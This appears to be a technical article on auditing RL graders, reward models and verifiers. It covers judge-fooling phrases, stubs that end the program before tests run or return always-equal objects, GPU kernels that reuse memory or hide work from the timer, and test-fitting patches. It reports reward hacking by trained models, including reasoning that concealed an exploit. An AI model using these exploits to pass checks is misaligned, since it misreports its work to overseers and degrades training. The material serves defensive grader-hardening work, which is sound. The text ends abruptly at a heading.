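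A learned reward model gives a score rather than a pass or fail, so its false positive rate can be measured only if the designer picks a passing mark. But the designer can still rank replies by score, including every possible one-token reply. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) did this for ten open reward models, scoring every token in their vocabularies as a reply to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Models trained for similar purposes ranked the tokens quite differently. Their rankings also changed with the framing of the question, and they tended to overvalue common words.

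That question asks for one word, so a high score for "love" is not a fault. To use the method as a probe, the designer needs tasks that no single word could complete, such as writing a program or explaining a diagnosis. The best-scoring token should then score well below an ordinary attempt. If it doesn't, the designer has found a single-token exploit.

The ranking is more useful when combined with the probability that a model would write each token. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* also ranks tokens by how likely ten Gemma language models are to give them as answers to its "best" and "worst" questions. "Love" comes second for all three instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, so training with a reward model that scores it highly could easily reinforce it.

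Scoring every possible reply is practical only when replies are very short. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token replies, so anything longer needs a selective search like Li's.

Strings from such a search can work on reward models too. Li and colleagues took strings found with a 3B Llama judge and tried them on a 70B reward model that scores replies from 1 to 5. Without any added string, 37.7% of a set of poor replies scored 4 or more. With the strongest strings, the figure averaged 80.9%. (Neither percentage fits a test of 100 replies, which is the reported number, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

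### From a fixed list to a search

Zhao's ten phrases are worth running because they take little compute and have already ruined a training run. But they test only for known triggers, and newer judges can have different ones. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 strings on two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% of problems but accepted "{" alone on 84.7%, so a developer who tried only the first string could have missed the problem. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 on more than 1.5% of problems, which is encouraging, though nobody had searched for strings that fool that model in particular.

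Zhao and colleagues extended the list with a simple search. They collected about 1.5 million short sentences and words, then used a small text-comparison model to find the ones closest in meaning to their known phrases. Among the results, "Let's do this step by step." fooled GPT-4o on 50.0% of GSM8K questions, and "mental process" fooled it on 16.1%.

A search that starts from known phrases tends to find similar ones. To find unrelated triggers, the designer can have the untrained model begin an answer to each of 50 questions, cut its outputs off after one to seven tokens, and grade the fragments. The designer must discard any fragment that contains the reference answer, or the search will count correct answers as exploits. The designer can then test each accepted fragment on the remaining tasks and add those that the grader keeps accepting to the list.

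## Near-miss answers in mathematics, proofs and tool calls

Suppose a task asks for 7 + 8, and the answer checker compares the first number in the reply with the correct answer, 15. An empty reply and a refusal contain no number, so the checker rejects them. It also rejects "0", a copy of the question (which starts with 7) and a list that counts up from 0. All five basic probes correctly score zero. But the checker accepts the wrong answer "15 looks too low. Final answer: 16" and rejects the right answer "7 + 8 = 15".

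Rule-based checkers often reject trivial outputs correctly because those outputs contain nothing that resembles the right answer. Their faults appear on outputs that are nearly right, or right but in an unusual form. Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, produces such outputs automatically. The designer takes a correct answer, changes it in a way that clearly breaks or preserves its correctness, and tests whether the checker scores the result correctly.

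### Graders with planted bugs

Ray fuzzed graders for three kinds of toy task: arithmetic, short Python functions and tool calls. A tool call is a request to run a program, usually written in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The workflow has five stages:

1. Write seed tasks, each with a prompt, a correct answer and a specification for the grader.
2. Generate outputs from them by applying different kinds of mutation.
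3. Run every output through two graders, one with deliberate bugs and one stricter.
4. Save a record of each verdict.
5. Calculate the results from the saved records alone.

An output that the buggy grader accepts and the strict one rejects points to a specific repair. The planted bugs are ordinary programming mistakes. The buggy math grader takes the first number it finds, needs no final-answer marker, ignores contradictory final answers and allows too large a numerical error. The JSON grader checks only that the required fields exist, so it accepts a wrong tool name, a wrong value, an extra field or a duplicate field. It also extracts a JSON object from surrounding text. The code grader runs only the visible tests, accepts printed text in place of a returned value and has no timeout.

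Averaged over ten runs, the false positive rates were 0.832 for math, 0.869 for JSON and 0.557 for code. The strict graders accepted none of the same wrong outputs. Ray also repaired the graders one step at a time, which shows how much each check contributed. For JSON, with 500 wrong tool calls:

| Check added | Wrong calls still accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields only | 437 |
| Correct tool name | 374 |
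| Correct argument values | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Nothing outside the JSON object | 0 |

In math, requiring a final-answer marker cut the accepted errors from 100 of 120 to 28. Checking for contradictions then removed none of those, and a tighter tolerance removed all 28. The contradiction check may still be useful, since the marker rule could already have removed the outputs the check was meant to catch. In code, refusing printed text cut the accepted errors from 55 of 100 to 26, and hidden tests removed the rest.

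The JSON counts fall by about 62, or three times that, at each step. Ray used eight kinds of JSON mutation, and 62 is about an eighth of 500, so the false positive rate seems mainly to reflect how many kinds are wrongly accepted. It is a poor measure of how often a model would make these mistakes.

The speed of Ray's search for exploits has a similar explanation. The search chose from a fixed pool of templates. Within two queries, it found an output that the buggy grader wrongly accepted in 94 of 100 math trials and 98 of 100 JSON trials, and within four queries it had found one in every trial. If a grader accepts five wrong outputs in six, two wrong outputs drawn at random will include at least one that it accepts about 97% of the time. The speed of discovery therefore adds little information beyond the false positive rate.

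A simple optimiser that learned which templates earned reward averaged a reward of 1.000 with the buggy JSON grader, but the strict grader accepted only 17.8% of its outputs. When the strict grader supplied the reward instead, it accepted 91.6%. This experiment did not train a language model, and it used the strict grader to define correctness. Ray wrote the bugs, the mutations and the strict graders, so their clean results cover only mistakes that Ray had thought of.

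In a more informative test, Ray ran 100 math outputs, 60 of them labelled wrong, through math-verify, a widely used open-source checker. It accepted all 40 correct outputs and 10 of the wrong ones. Those ten mentioned the right value in prose but didn't mark it as the final answer. Whether accepting them was an error depends on the task's instructions, and Ray describes the result as a mismatch with a stricter rule. A checker that used the algebra library SymPy and required a marked final answer rejected all ten and accepted the 40 correct outputs.

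### Correct answers that checkers reject

Ray's strict graders had no trouble with the correct answers in those tests, but rejecting correct answers is the more common fault in rule-based math checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics at least 99% of the answers such checkers accept are correct, but the checkers recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions they recognise 35% to 58%. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. (That is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false negative rate.)

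Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured which correct forms cause the trouble. The audit took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that preserve their meaning, such as writing 1/2 as 0.5 or adding a space. Any rejection is then an error, with no need for a person or another model to judge it. Xin scored each checker only on the forms it claims to handle:

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
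|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions |
| math-verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| math-verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation |

The two math-verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. The library's default configuration is for LaTeX, the notation in which models usually write mathematics. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of its failures, and these mistakes are easy to fix once noticed. For example, it accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

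The string normaliser ranked first, but it accepted none of the answers inside a LaTeX box, because it is built to receive answers that another program has already extracted. The ranking is therefore not a guide to which checker to use. A designer who tells the model to box its answers and then calls this checker directly would give every correct output a zero. Gupta and Joshi note that the choice of extraction method alone can change a model's score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

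The cascade's failures were all crashes. It never rejected a correct answer that it could parse. Crashes and wrong rejections need different fixes, but the model would receive the same reward for either in a training run that counts a crash as zero.

Error rates in a training run would differ from Xin's percentages, because models do not produce all these forms equally often. The audit also did not train any models. The effect on training depends on whether the model can produce a form that the checker accepts. If two of eight attempts are correct and only one ends in a full stop, GRPO rewards the one without the full stop and treats the other as wrong. The model learns to leave out the full stop, which does little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite models that adapted in this way by boxing their answers or, when a checker rejected English, by answering in Chinese. If every correct attempt has the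 rejected form, the model learns nothing from the task.

They also cite a training comparison in which repairing these errors raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. The repair, called TinyV, used a small language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected, and it made each training step 6% longer. TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported, so anyone who copies the idea should test the small model with wrong answers too.

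Fuzzing needs correct variants as well as wrong ones, just as the simpler probes need a reference solution as a control. For a math checker, the correct variants should include the reference answer with a final full stop, with a line break, with a unit, in a box, and as an equivalent fraction, wherever the instructions allow these forms.

### Errors within the tolerance

The cascade in Xin's audit also accepted some wrong answers. Its numeric step allows an error proportional to the reference:

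|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

The allowed error is 0.05 for a reference of 500, so 501 fails, but it is 1 for a reference of 10,000, so 10,001 passes. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected every one with a reference below 10,000 and accepted the other 206. The overall false positive rate was 16.0%, but the rule misses every off-by-one error when the reference is 10,000 or more. With a reference of 250,000, it would accept fifty wrong whole numbers.

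Testing with the reference answer plus one takes almost no effort, but it finds this fault only on tasks with large answers. The fix is to compare whole numbers exactly unless the task allows rounding.

A more systematic method is to test both sides of the tolerance. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) adopted harder mutations because the changes in its initial audit were so conspicuous that they could overstate the grader's reliability. The new audit shifted numbers by 0.5 to 10 times the permitted error, and the grader accepted all 7,065 valid answers near the limit. However, this method doesn't check whether the permitted error is appropriate, so it would confirm that Xin's cascade applies its rule correctly but miss that the rule is wrong for whole numbers.

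In a separate set of 1,200 cases from the same work, the grader's verdict differed from the expected one nine times. In six of those cases, it rejected a valid answer because the answer described the correct shape but divided its surface into different pieces.

### Tool calls that do too much

A tool call can have the right name and arguments and still be a mistake, for example because the agent makes it twice. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested for this on the benchmarks AppWorld, where agents use simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena, where they fill in forms and order items on a business website. Abrich edited correct runs by leaving out work, changing a requested value or adding something nobody had asked for.

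The graders handled missing and wrong work well. AppWorld's rejected all 168 such runs. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93, and the nine it accepted were correct because the field that the edit left blank already had the right default value. AppWorld's tests were less reliable with extra actions. When Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld runs, the tests accepted six duplicates that changed the data, covering every version of two task templates. In one template, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests, but a run that sent four also passed because the tests matched requests to people without counting the requests.

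Another 33 of the repeated writes passed, but they made no counted change to the data. A mutation that looks harmful may do nothing, so Abrich inspected the saved data before calling a pass a false positive.

When WorkArena's grader ran only once, after the form was submitted, it accepted all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. The page set a warning flag when an extra field was changed, but submitting the form loaded a new page, which cleared the flag. Running the grader after every field caught some of these errors, but it missed an extra text field filled in last.

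A duplicate earns the same reward as the correct run in these cases, so training would neither teach a model to send duplicates nor discourage it from sending them. An agent that retries after a slow response could keep retrying. With a count added, AppWorld's two faulty templates rejected all six duplicates and no correct runs. Abrich chose the edits after reading the graders' code, so the results show that these gaps exist but don't show how common they are.

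### Testing Gaia2's verifier in both directions

Froger and colleagues tested Gaia2's verifier with altered reference actions, including some changes that should keep a run valid and others that should invalidate it. Under the verifier's rules, for instance, replying to the wrong email should fail, while rewording the reply or swapping two independent actions should pass. The verifier also compares how often the agent and the reference used each tool that changes something, so a duplicate payment request would fail.

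These tests are quick enough to repeat after every edit to the verifier. However, altered reference actions may not resemble what an agent really does, so the researchers also used the 450 human-labelled runs. The verifier accepted 95% of the correct runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. For an LLM judge that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt, only 53% of the accepted runs were correct.

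The team had tuned the prompts of the verifier's LLM judge for Llama 3.3 70B. When Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the judge instead, the verifier accepted 89% of correct runs, down from 95%. A designer who changes the judge model should therefore rerun the correct variants, even if the new model is stronger.

The verifier is designed to reject a run if the agent sends a message through a different app from the one in the reference, even when either app would be correct. Froger and colleagues assume that the task's wording rules out such alternatives, which is reasonable only if the wording names the app.

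### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A reward based on formal proof can accept a wrong answer even when the proof is valid. The model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows and that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person or, often, a language model has translated that statement from ordinary mathematics, and the kernel does not check whether the translation is faithful. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that turned answers into formal statements and then proved them. Of the answers it accepted, 15.5% were wrong.

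*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks in 13 versions. Its automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. The versions overlap and many warnings are harmless, so these counts are not error rates. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398, mostly because its files contained axioms, which Lean accepts without proof and which a solver could simply cite.

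A statement is vacuous if its hypotheses contradict each other, which makes it true whatever it concludes, because anything follows from a contradiction. An early version of the benchmark CombiBench included a problem about an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. The formal translation defined "minimal" to mean that no number smaller than N is a period. But zero is smaller than N, and every word matches itself when shifted by zero places, so the hypothesis was false. A model could derive the contradiction in a few lines and "prove" the theorem without any combinatorics. Requiring the smaller number to be positive fixes the error.

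The trivial probe for contradictory hypotheses keeps the hypotheses, replaces the conclusion with "False" and runs Lean's automatic proof methods. If one succeeds, the statement is vacuous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues include such a check. It doesn't need a reference proof, which many proof tasks lack. Failure to prove "False" is weaker evidence that the hypotheses are consistent, since the automatic methods may miss a contradiction that takes several steps to derive.

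In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) test finished proofs by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking whether the same proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. They added this check after a language model approved the translation of a formula about Fresnel integrals whose hypotheses could not all hold. In training, the reward function could run the same test on every proof the kernel accepts.

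Neither probe finds a statement that is consistent but easier than the intended one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how an AI system called Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124 in a weaker form than Erdős had meant, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof. Catching these cases requires a comparison with the original text. Mei and Douglas combine language-model reviews with the vacuity test and, where possible, a numerical check that evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. Compared with GPT-5.5 as the only judge, the combination let fewer errors through but flagged more correct statements:

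| Dataset | Accepted statements that were wrong: GPT-5.5 | Combination | Correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Beyond Compilation (graduate mathematics) | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

Flagging 45% of correct statements would be disastrous in a grader. It may be acceptable when filtering training tasks, because discarding a statement loses some data but never penalises a correct proof.

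A mistranslation can also make a statement impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty statements that two models had failed to prove. One model then proved three of them, and the other proved two. In training, an unprovable task yields no reward, so every attempt at it is wasted. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, three false statements passed several rounds of AI review before a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking the statement whenever proof attempts keep failing.

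The software around the kernel needs its own test. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug allowed some unfinished proofs to pass without reaching the kernel, and at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists other ways to cheat, including replacing the theorem with an easier one of the same name, stopping the compiler early and adding unproven assumptions. A designer can try each of these on a false statement such as 1 = 2, which has no valid proof, so the grader is faulty if it accepts any of them.

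## Wrong programs that pass their tests

A test suite runs a program on a few inputs, so a wrong program passes if it gives the right answers on those. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of reward hacking, includes an example prompt to write a function that checks whether a list contains a given sublist. The three tests for this function all use the list [2, 4, 3, 5, 7]. The right answer is False for the sublist [3, 7], True for [4, 3] and False for [1, 6].

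A stub is a placeholder program that does none of the work. Six stubs for this task give these results:

| Stub | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 of 3 |
| Always returns False | 2 of 3 |
| Returns the first list unchanged | 0 of 3 |
| Prints "False" instead of returning it | 0 of 3 |
| Ends the program with a success status | No test runs, but the grader may record a pass |
| Returns an object that equals everything | 3 of 3 |

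If two of a function's three tests expect False and the third expects True, a program that always returns False earns two thirds of the marks when the grader gives partial credit and none when every test has to pass. A designer should try each common return value, because always returning True would pass only one of these tests.

The early exit works because many graders run the tests as a program and read its exit status, a number that is zero if the program finished without an error. A function that ends the program with status zero stops it before any test has run, and the status is the same as if three tests had passed. The always-equal object works because Python lets an object define its own rule for equality. If that rule always returns true, the object counts as equal to whatever a test compares it with.

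Three of these stubs would have caught failures described earlier. Constants and echoed inputs passed in Avalon-M1's environments, and printed text passed in Ray's faulty code grader. The empty function fails bug-repair tasks whose tests must fail before the fix, but its equivalent passed in a popular benchmark of GPU programs.

### Ending the program before the tests run

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on difficult programming-contest problems. Their grader accepted the early exit and the always-equal object, both from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Passing the tests earned 4 points if the reply included its reasoning, and correct formatting earned up to 1 more. An early exit in the right format therefore scored 5, the same as a correct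 solution, while an honest attempt that failed scored 1. In a group of 32 with one early exit and 31 such failures, GRPO would give the early exit an advantage of about 5.6.

In one set of runs, the system prompt described the exploits. The pass rate rose for all four models, but a stricter grader kept for auditing accepted almost none of the programs. Telling the models not to cheat delayed the cheating and made it somewhat less common, but didn't prevent it.

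In another set, the prompt mentioned no exploits, but the researchers had first fine-tuned the models on documents about the testing software. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B came to rely mainly on early exits. Gemma usually submitted only the exit call, which is the same as the stub in the table. The always-equal object worked just as well against this grader but never became the main exploit.

The researchers supplied the relevant knowledge in both sets of runs, so the results don't show how often a model would find the exit on its own. Still, running a one-line program before training would have exposed the fault. Reading the models' reasoning during training would have been less reliable, because nearly all of Gemma's and Llama's reasoning in the second set either omitted the exploit or presented it as legitimate.

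The stricter grader rejects both stubs. It calls the function in a separate process, counts a missing return value as a failure and compares the returned value with the expected answer as text. Programs can also tamper with the test runner. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make this harder in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* by grading in a separate sandbox that receives only the expected output files.

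The stricter grader still accepts a function that contains a list of the expected answers. In the second set of runs, most of the two Qwen models' passes under this grader came from such hardcoding.

### GPU programs that do no work

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU), for example to multiply two matrices. In KernelBench, which developers have used both as a benchmark and for training, a model receives a working PyTorch program and has to write a faster equivalent. The harness compares the two programs' outputs on random inputs, then times both. The speedup is the original program's time divided by the new one's, so a kernel that does nothing gets a very large speedup if it passes the comparison.

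*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that some empty kernels passed. The harness ran the original program first, then freed the memory that held its output without erasing it. A kernel that requested space for its output and wrote nothing could get the same memory back, with the correct answer already in it.

Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search in which language models write kernels, appeared to make PyTorch code 10 to 100 times faster. The company later said that in a number of cases the system had used a memory exploit to avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) links one of Sakana's matrix kernels to this exploit, which reused memory.

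The training setup in *Kevin* avoids the problem by running the submitted kernel before the original program. Testing an empty kernel would have revealed the fault before training, though perhaps only after several tries, since a program doesn't always get the same block of memory back.

Other KernelBench tasks had a constant as the correct answer. For METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a study by an AI evaluation organisation, researchers removed 45 of 250 tasks, including some that a trivial kernel could pass:

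- One type of task averages the output of softmax, which turns n numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The average is 1/n whatever the input.
- Some outputs hardly vary because they average many random numbers. The mean squared difference between two lists of 500,000 standard normal numbers is about 2, with a typical deviation of 0.004. The benchmark allowed an error of 0.01, so always answering 2 would pass about 99% of the time.
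- Some correct outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, so with the same allowed error, a block of zeros passes.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel that seemed to be 123.6 times as fast as the original. The task ends by applying softmax to a single number, which always gives 1, then taking the hyperbolic tangent and multiplying by a fixed factor, so the correct output is always the same constant. The kernel writes that constant to every element of the output. It also contains code for the computationally intensive earlier steps, but never uses their result.

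The kernel's answer is correct for every input, so the comparison result is right. The fault is in the task, much as it is when an airline request requires no action. Stanford's developers have since changed such tasks so that their outputs depend on the inputs.

When Lange and colleagues at Sakana excluded every task they considered compromised from a set of 200 KernelBench tasks, their optimiser's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49. Only 22 of the 200 had outputs that barely depended on the input. Most of the other excluded tasks had an inefficient original program, so much of the lost speedup came from easy targets rather than from skipped computation.

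A designer can find constant tasks by submitting a block of zeros, a block of ones and the original program's output for a different random input. The last is the most useful because the designer doesn't have to guess the constant.

### Kernels that never run

An unchanged copy of the original PyTorch program passes the correctness check with a speedup of about 1. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for correctness plus the speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. Without further checks, the copy would earn about 2 of a possible 4 points.

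An earlier project, AutoTriton, gave zero reward to any program without the marker that declares a kernel. Models can satisfy that rule by writing a kernel and never calling it. Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of the released AutoTriton model's outputs on the first level of KernelBench were hacking cases.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, require the code that the harness calls to refer to a kernel, directly or through other functions. Liu and colleagues instead record which kernels run and reject a program if none does. Three variants of the original program show how these rules differ:

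| Added to the original program | Must refer to a kernel | Must run a kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel that nothing calls | Rejects | Rejects |
| A kernel in a branch that never executes | Accepts | Rejects |
| A kernel that copies the finished result | Accepts | Accepts |

Tehrani and colleagues saw all three variants during their work, although they don't report how often. After the automatic check, they have GPT-5 read the code to look for kernels that do nothing useful. A designer can also test such a judge with these variants.

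### Work hidden from the timer

A kernel can do all the work and still get a false speedup. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that 82 of 250 kernels from an early training run (32.8%) put work on a second stream, a separate queue of GPU operations that KernelBench's timer did not cover. The overall speedup appeared to be 18×. *CUDA-L1* argues that developers cannot anticipate such problems before training.

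That is too pessimistic about empty and constant kernels, which anyone could have tried, but it is fairer about the timing fault. A designer could test for this fault by running the original program on a second stream and checking that its speedup stays near 1, but they would have to think of streams first.

A more general check compares the measured time with the hardware's limits. Stanford's developers calculate that multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes at least 0.138 milliseconds on an H100 GPU at the precision they consider, so a faster result must be wrong. This check catches only extreme cases, because a kernel with a false speedup can still take longer than the minimum time.

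Stubs won't find every error in a grader, even one with a sound timer. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, rejected 589 agent submissions, 14.5% of the total, as exploits. In the most common type, 259 submissions did the arithmetic at a lower precision than the task required and converted the result back. Another 67 saved the correct output during the correctness check and returned it again during timing. To test for the precision problem, a designer can run the original program at the lower precision and see whether the grader accepts it.

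### Patches that fit only the tests

Many coding agents train on bug-repair tasks from real software repositories. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), one known way to cheat on these tasks is to write a patch that treats the tested inputs as special cases.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often this is possible on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug repairs. The current version, from November 2026, checks suspected exploits as follows:

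1. An attacking model reads the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the issue.
2. The benchmark's harness runs the tests on the patches in which the attacker is reasonably confident.
3. A program compares the changed lines of each passing patch with the reference patch and discards copies.
4. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs on the reference patch and on the suspect one, and any stable difference in the results makes the suspect an exploit.

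Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of these, its only passing patches matched the reference fix except for trivial changes, such as writing "return None" as "return". That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4% of the 49. The June version of the study, which lacked these execution checks, reported 28.6%.

A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found exploits on more than twice as many tasks. Its figures are averages over three runs:

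| Attacker | Tasks with any difference from the reference | Tasks with a difference on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Such a rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The last row is probably the closest to training, because its attackers, like a model in training, didn't see the reference patch. But they were told to cheat, and a model in training normally isn't.

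The first column also includes some debatable cases. One patch for a version-comparison bug handled "1.14dev", the version in the issue, but still crashed on "1.14rc1", which makes it more an incomplete fix than a trick. Someone who read Sonnet 4's passing patches judged that eight of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had a genuine hack.

Some of those patches are blatantly written to fit the tests. One checks which functions are running and behaves correctly only inside two named tests. Another applies a database setting only if the certificate file has the name used in the test. A third returns the same fixed bytes for every input of a certain type, so it is effectively a constant stub inside an otherwise working program. The basic constant probe would miss it because "0" isn't the test's expected value.

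A designer could find such patches by changing the names and values in the tests, then running the reference patch to get the new expected answers. This resembles the renaming test for the train puzzles. The changed tests would catch the patch that depends on a file name, but would miss a partial fix if the new inputs happened to avoid the broken case.

### When the exploit is the correct fix

Sonnet 5.5 often produced the correct fix when Rajan removed the reference from its prompt. Over three runs, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) had the same changed lines as the reference, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the prompt included the reference as the fix to avoid. Sonnet described one of its supposed exploits as a "minimal true fix".

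Rajan attributes this to many bugs needing only a line or two of new code. For these bugs, the shortest patch that passes the tests is the real repair, and an attacker that doesn't know the repair can't avoid it. Sonnet may also have memorised some fixes, because SWE-bench Verified consists of public code.

Passing the tests isn't enough to confirm that a patch is an exploit, even if the attacker intended one. Comparing the text is easy and removes exact copies. Running the code removes patches that look different but do the same thing, such as two ways of converting a block of memory to bytes. The scripts try only about ten inputs, so they can still miss a difference.

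### Wrong patches already used for training

Rajan applied the same method to patches that had already been used to train a model. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 records of agents' work on coding tasks with planted bugs, which it had used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B. It had kept each record because its patch passed the tests, so the tests selected the training data much as a reward would.

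Rajan ran 873 accepted patches alongside the reference fixes:

| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Different result on at least one input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Different result on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made the final judgement on the 169 patches that differed on a described case. It judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless (for example, because they returned the same items in another order) and 18 unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and judged 32 others wrong, which gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled these cases.

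The 873 patches also exclude those identical to the reference, which made up about 7% of the patches Rajan extracted. The share of wrong patches among all accepted patches is therefore probably slightly lower. Rajan did not choose the 12 repositories in the sample at random.

One wrong patch checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. Another implemented a login service without its HTTPS and signature checks. The second is arguably worse in practice, though it may have been an ordinary omission. Both passed the tests, so both became examples for the model to imitate.

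Wrong fixes were somewhat rarer in two other public training sets, at 5.4% of 485 patches in R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 in Open-SWE-Traces. The methods differed slightly, so the ranking isn't certain. Rajan doesn't test whether training on wrong fixes harms the model.

The share of hackable tasks can be much higher than the share of passing patches that are wrong. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, attackers found exploits on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, Rajan's review confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%). Both figures are lower bounds, and the second excludes tasks that had already been repaired.

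### Repair tests that reject the right answer

A test added to catch a wrong patch may also reject a correct one. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write 111 such tests and ran them on the reference patches, which are known to be correct. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, so adding any of them to a reward function would give the correct solution zero reward.

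The mistakes were often simple. In a related run, one test imported code from the wrong place, and another required a function that encodes HTML characters to decode them.

An LLM judge was not a reliable substitute for running the tests. Across four runs, it predicted 92 times that a test would block an exploit. Running the tests could verify or refute 61 of those predictions, and only 31 were correct. In the run without a check against the reference, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

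Rajan later required every new test to pass on the reference and fail on the wrong patch. This produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches that a larger search had found in the SWE-smith data.

A test can meet those two conditions and still reject some correct solutions, because the reference is only one way to fix the bug. In 15 of the harmless cases from the SWE-smith data, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. A test written to match the reference could reject a patch like that, so it helps to run new tests on several independently written correct patches as well.

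## Which accepted outputs a model learns to produce

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately against two flawed arithmetic graders. One gave full marks to any reply containing the word "python", and the other to any reply containing "Certainly", so a test reply with only the accepted word would score 100% with either grader. After training, 64.3% of the model's answers were correct with the "Certainly" grader and 0.6% with the "python" grader, compared with 85.6% with a grader that didn't have the flaw.

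A high floor therefore shows that the grader rewards useless outputs, but not how much damage training will do.

### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

Gupta and Joshi draw a general explanation from the 58 studies in their survey, based on whether a grader's errors are random or systematic. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. It is systematic if it depends on something else in the output, such as a keyword. Training can teach a model to trigger systematic errors, for example by writing the keyword, but not random ones. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the model can trigger may stop its progress (a plateau) or reverse it (a collapse).

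Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without the flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, even though the corresponding J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

Egashira and colleagues also tested graders that made random errors. When the grader accepted half of all wrong answers at random, Qwen scored 82.2%, 3.4 points below the clean run. OLMo3-7B lost more, falling from 93.5% to 87.4%, and to 80.0% when the grader randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Random errors therefore lower scores in a run of fixed length, but far less than "python", which left OLMo at 2.0%.

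The survey's evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained one, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Why one keyword did more harm than another

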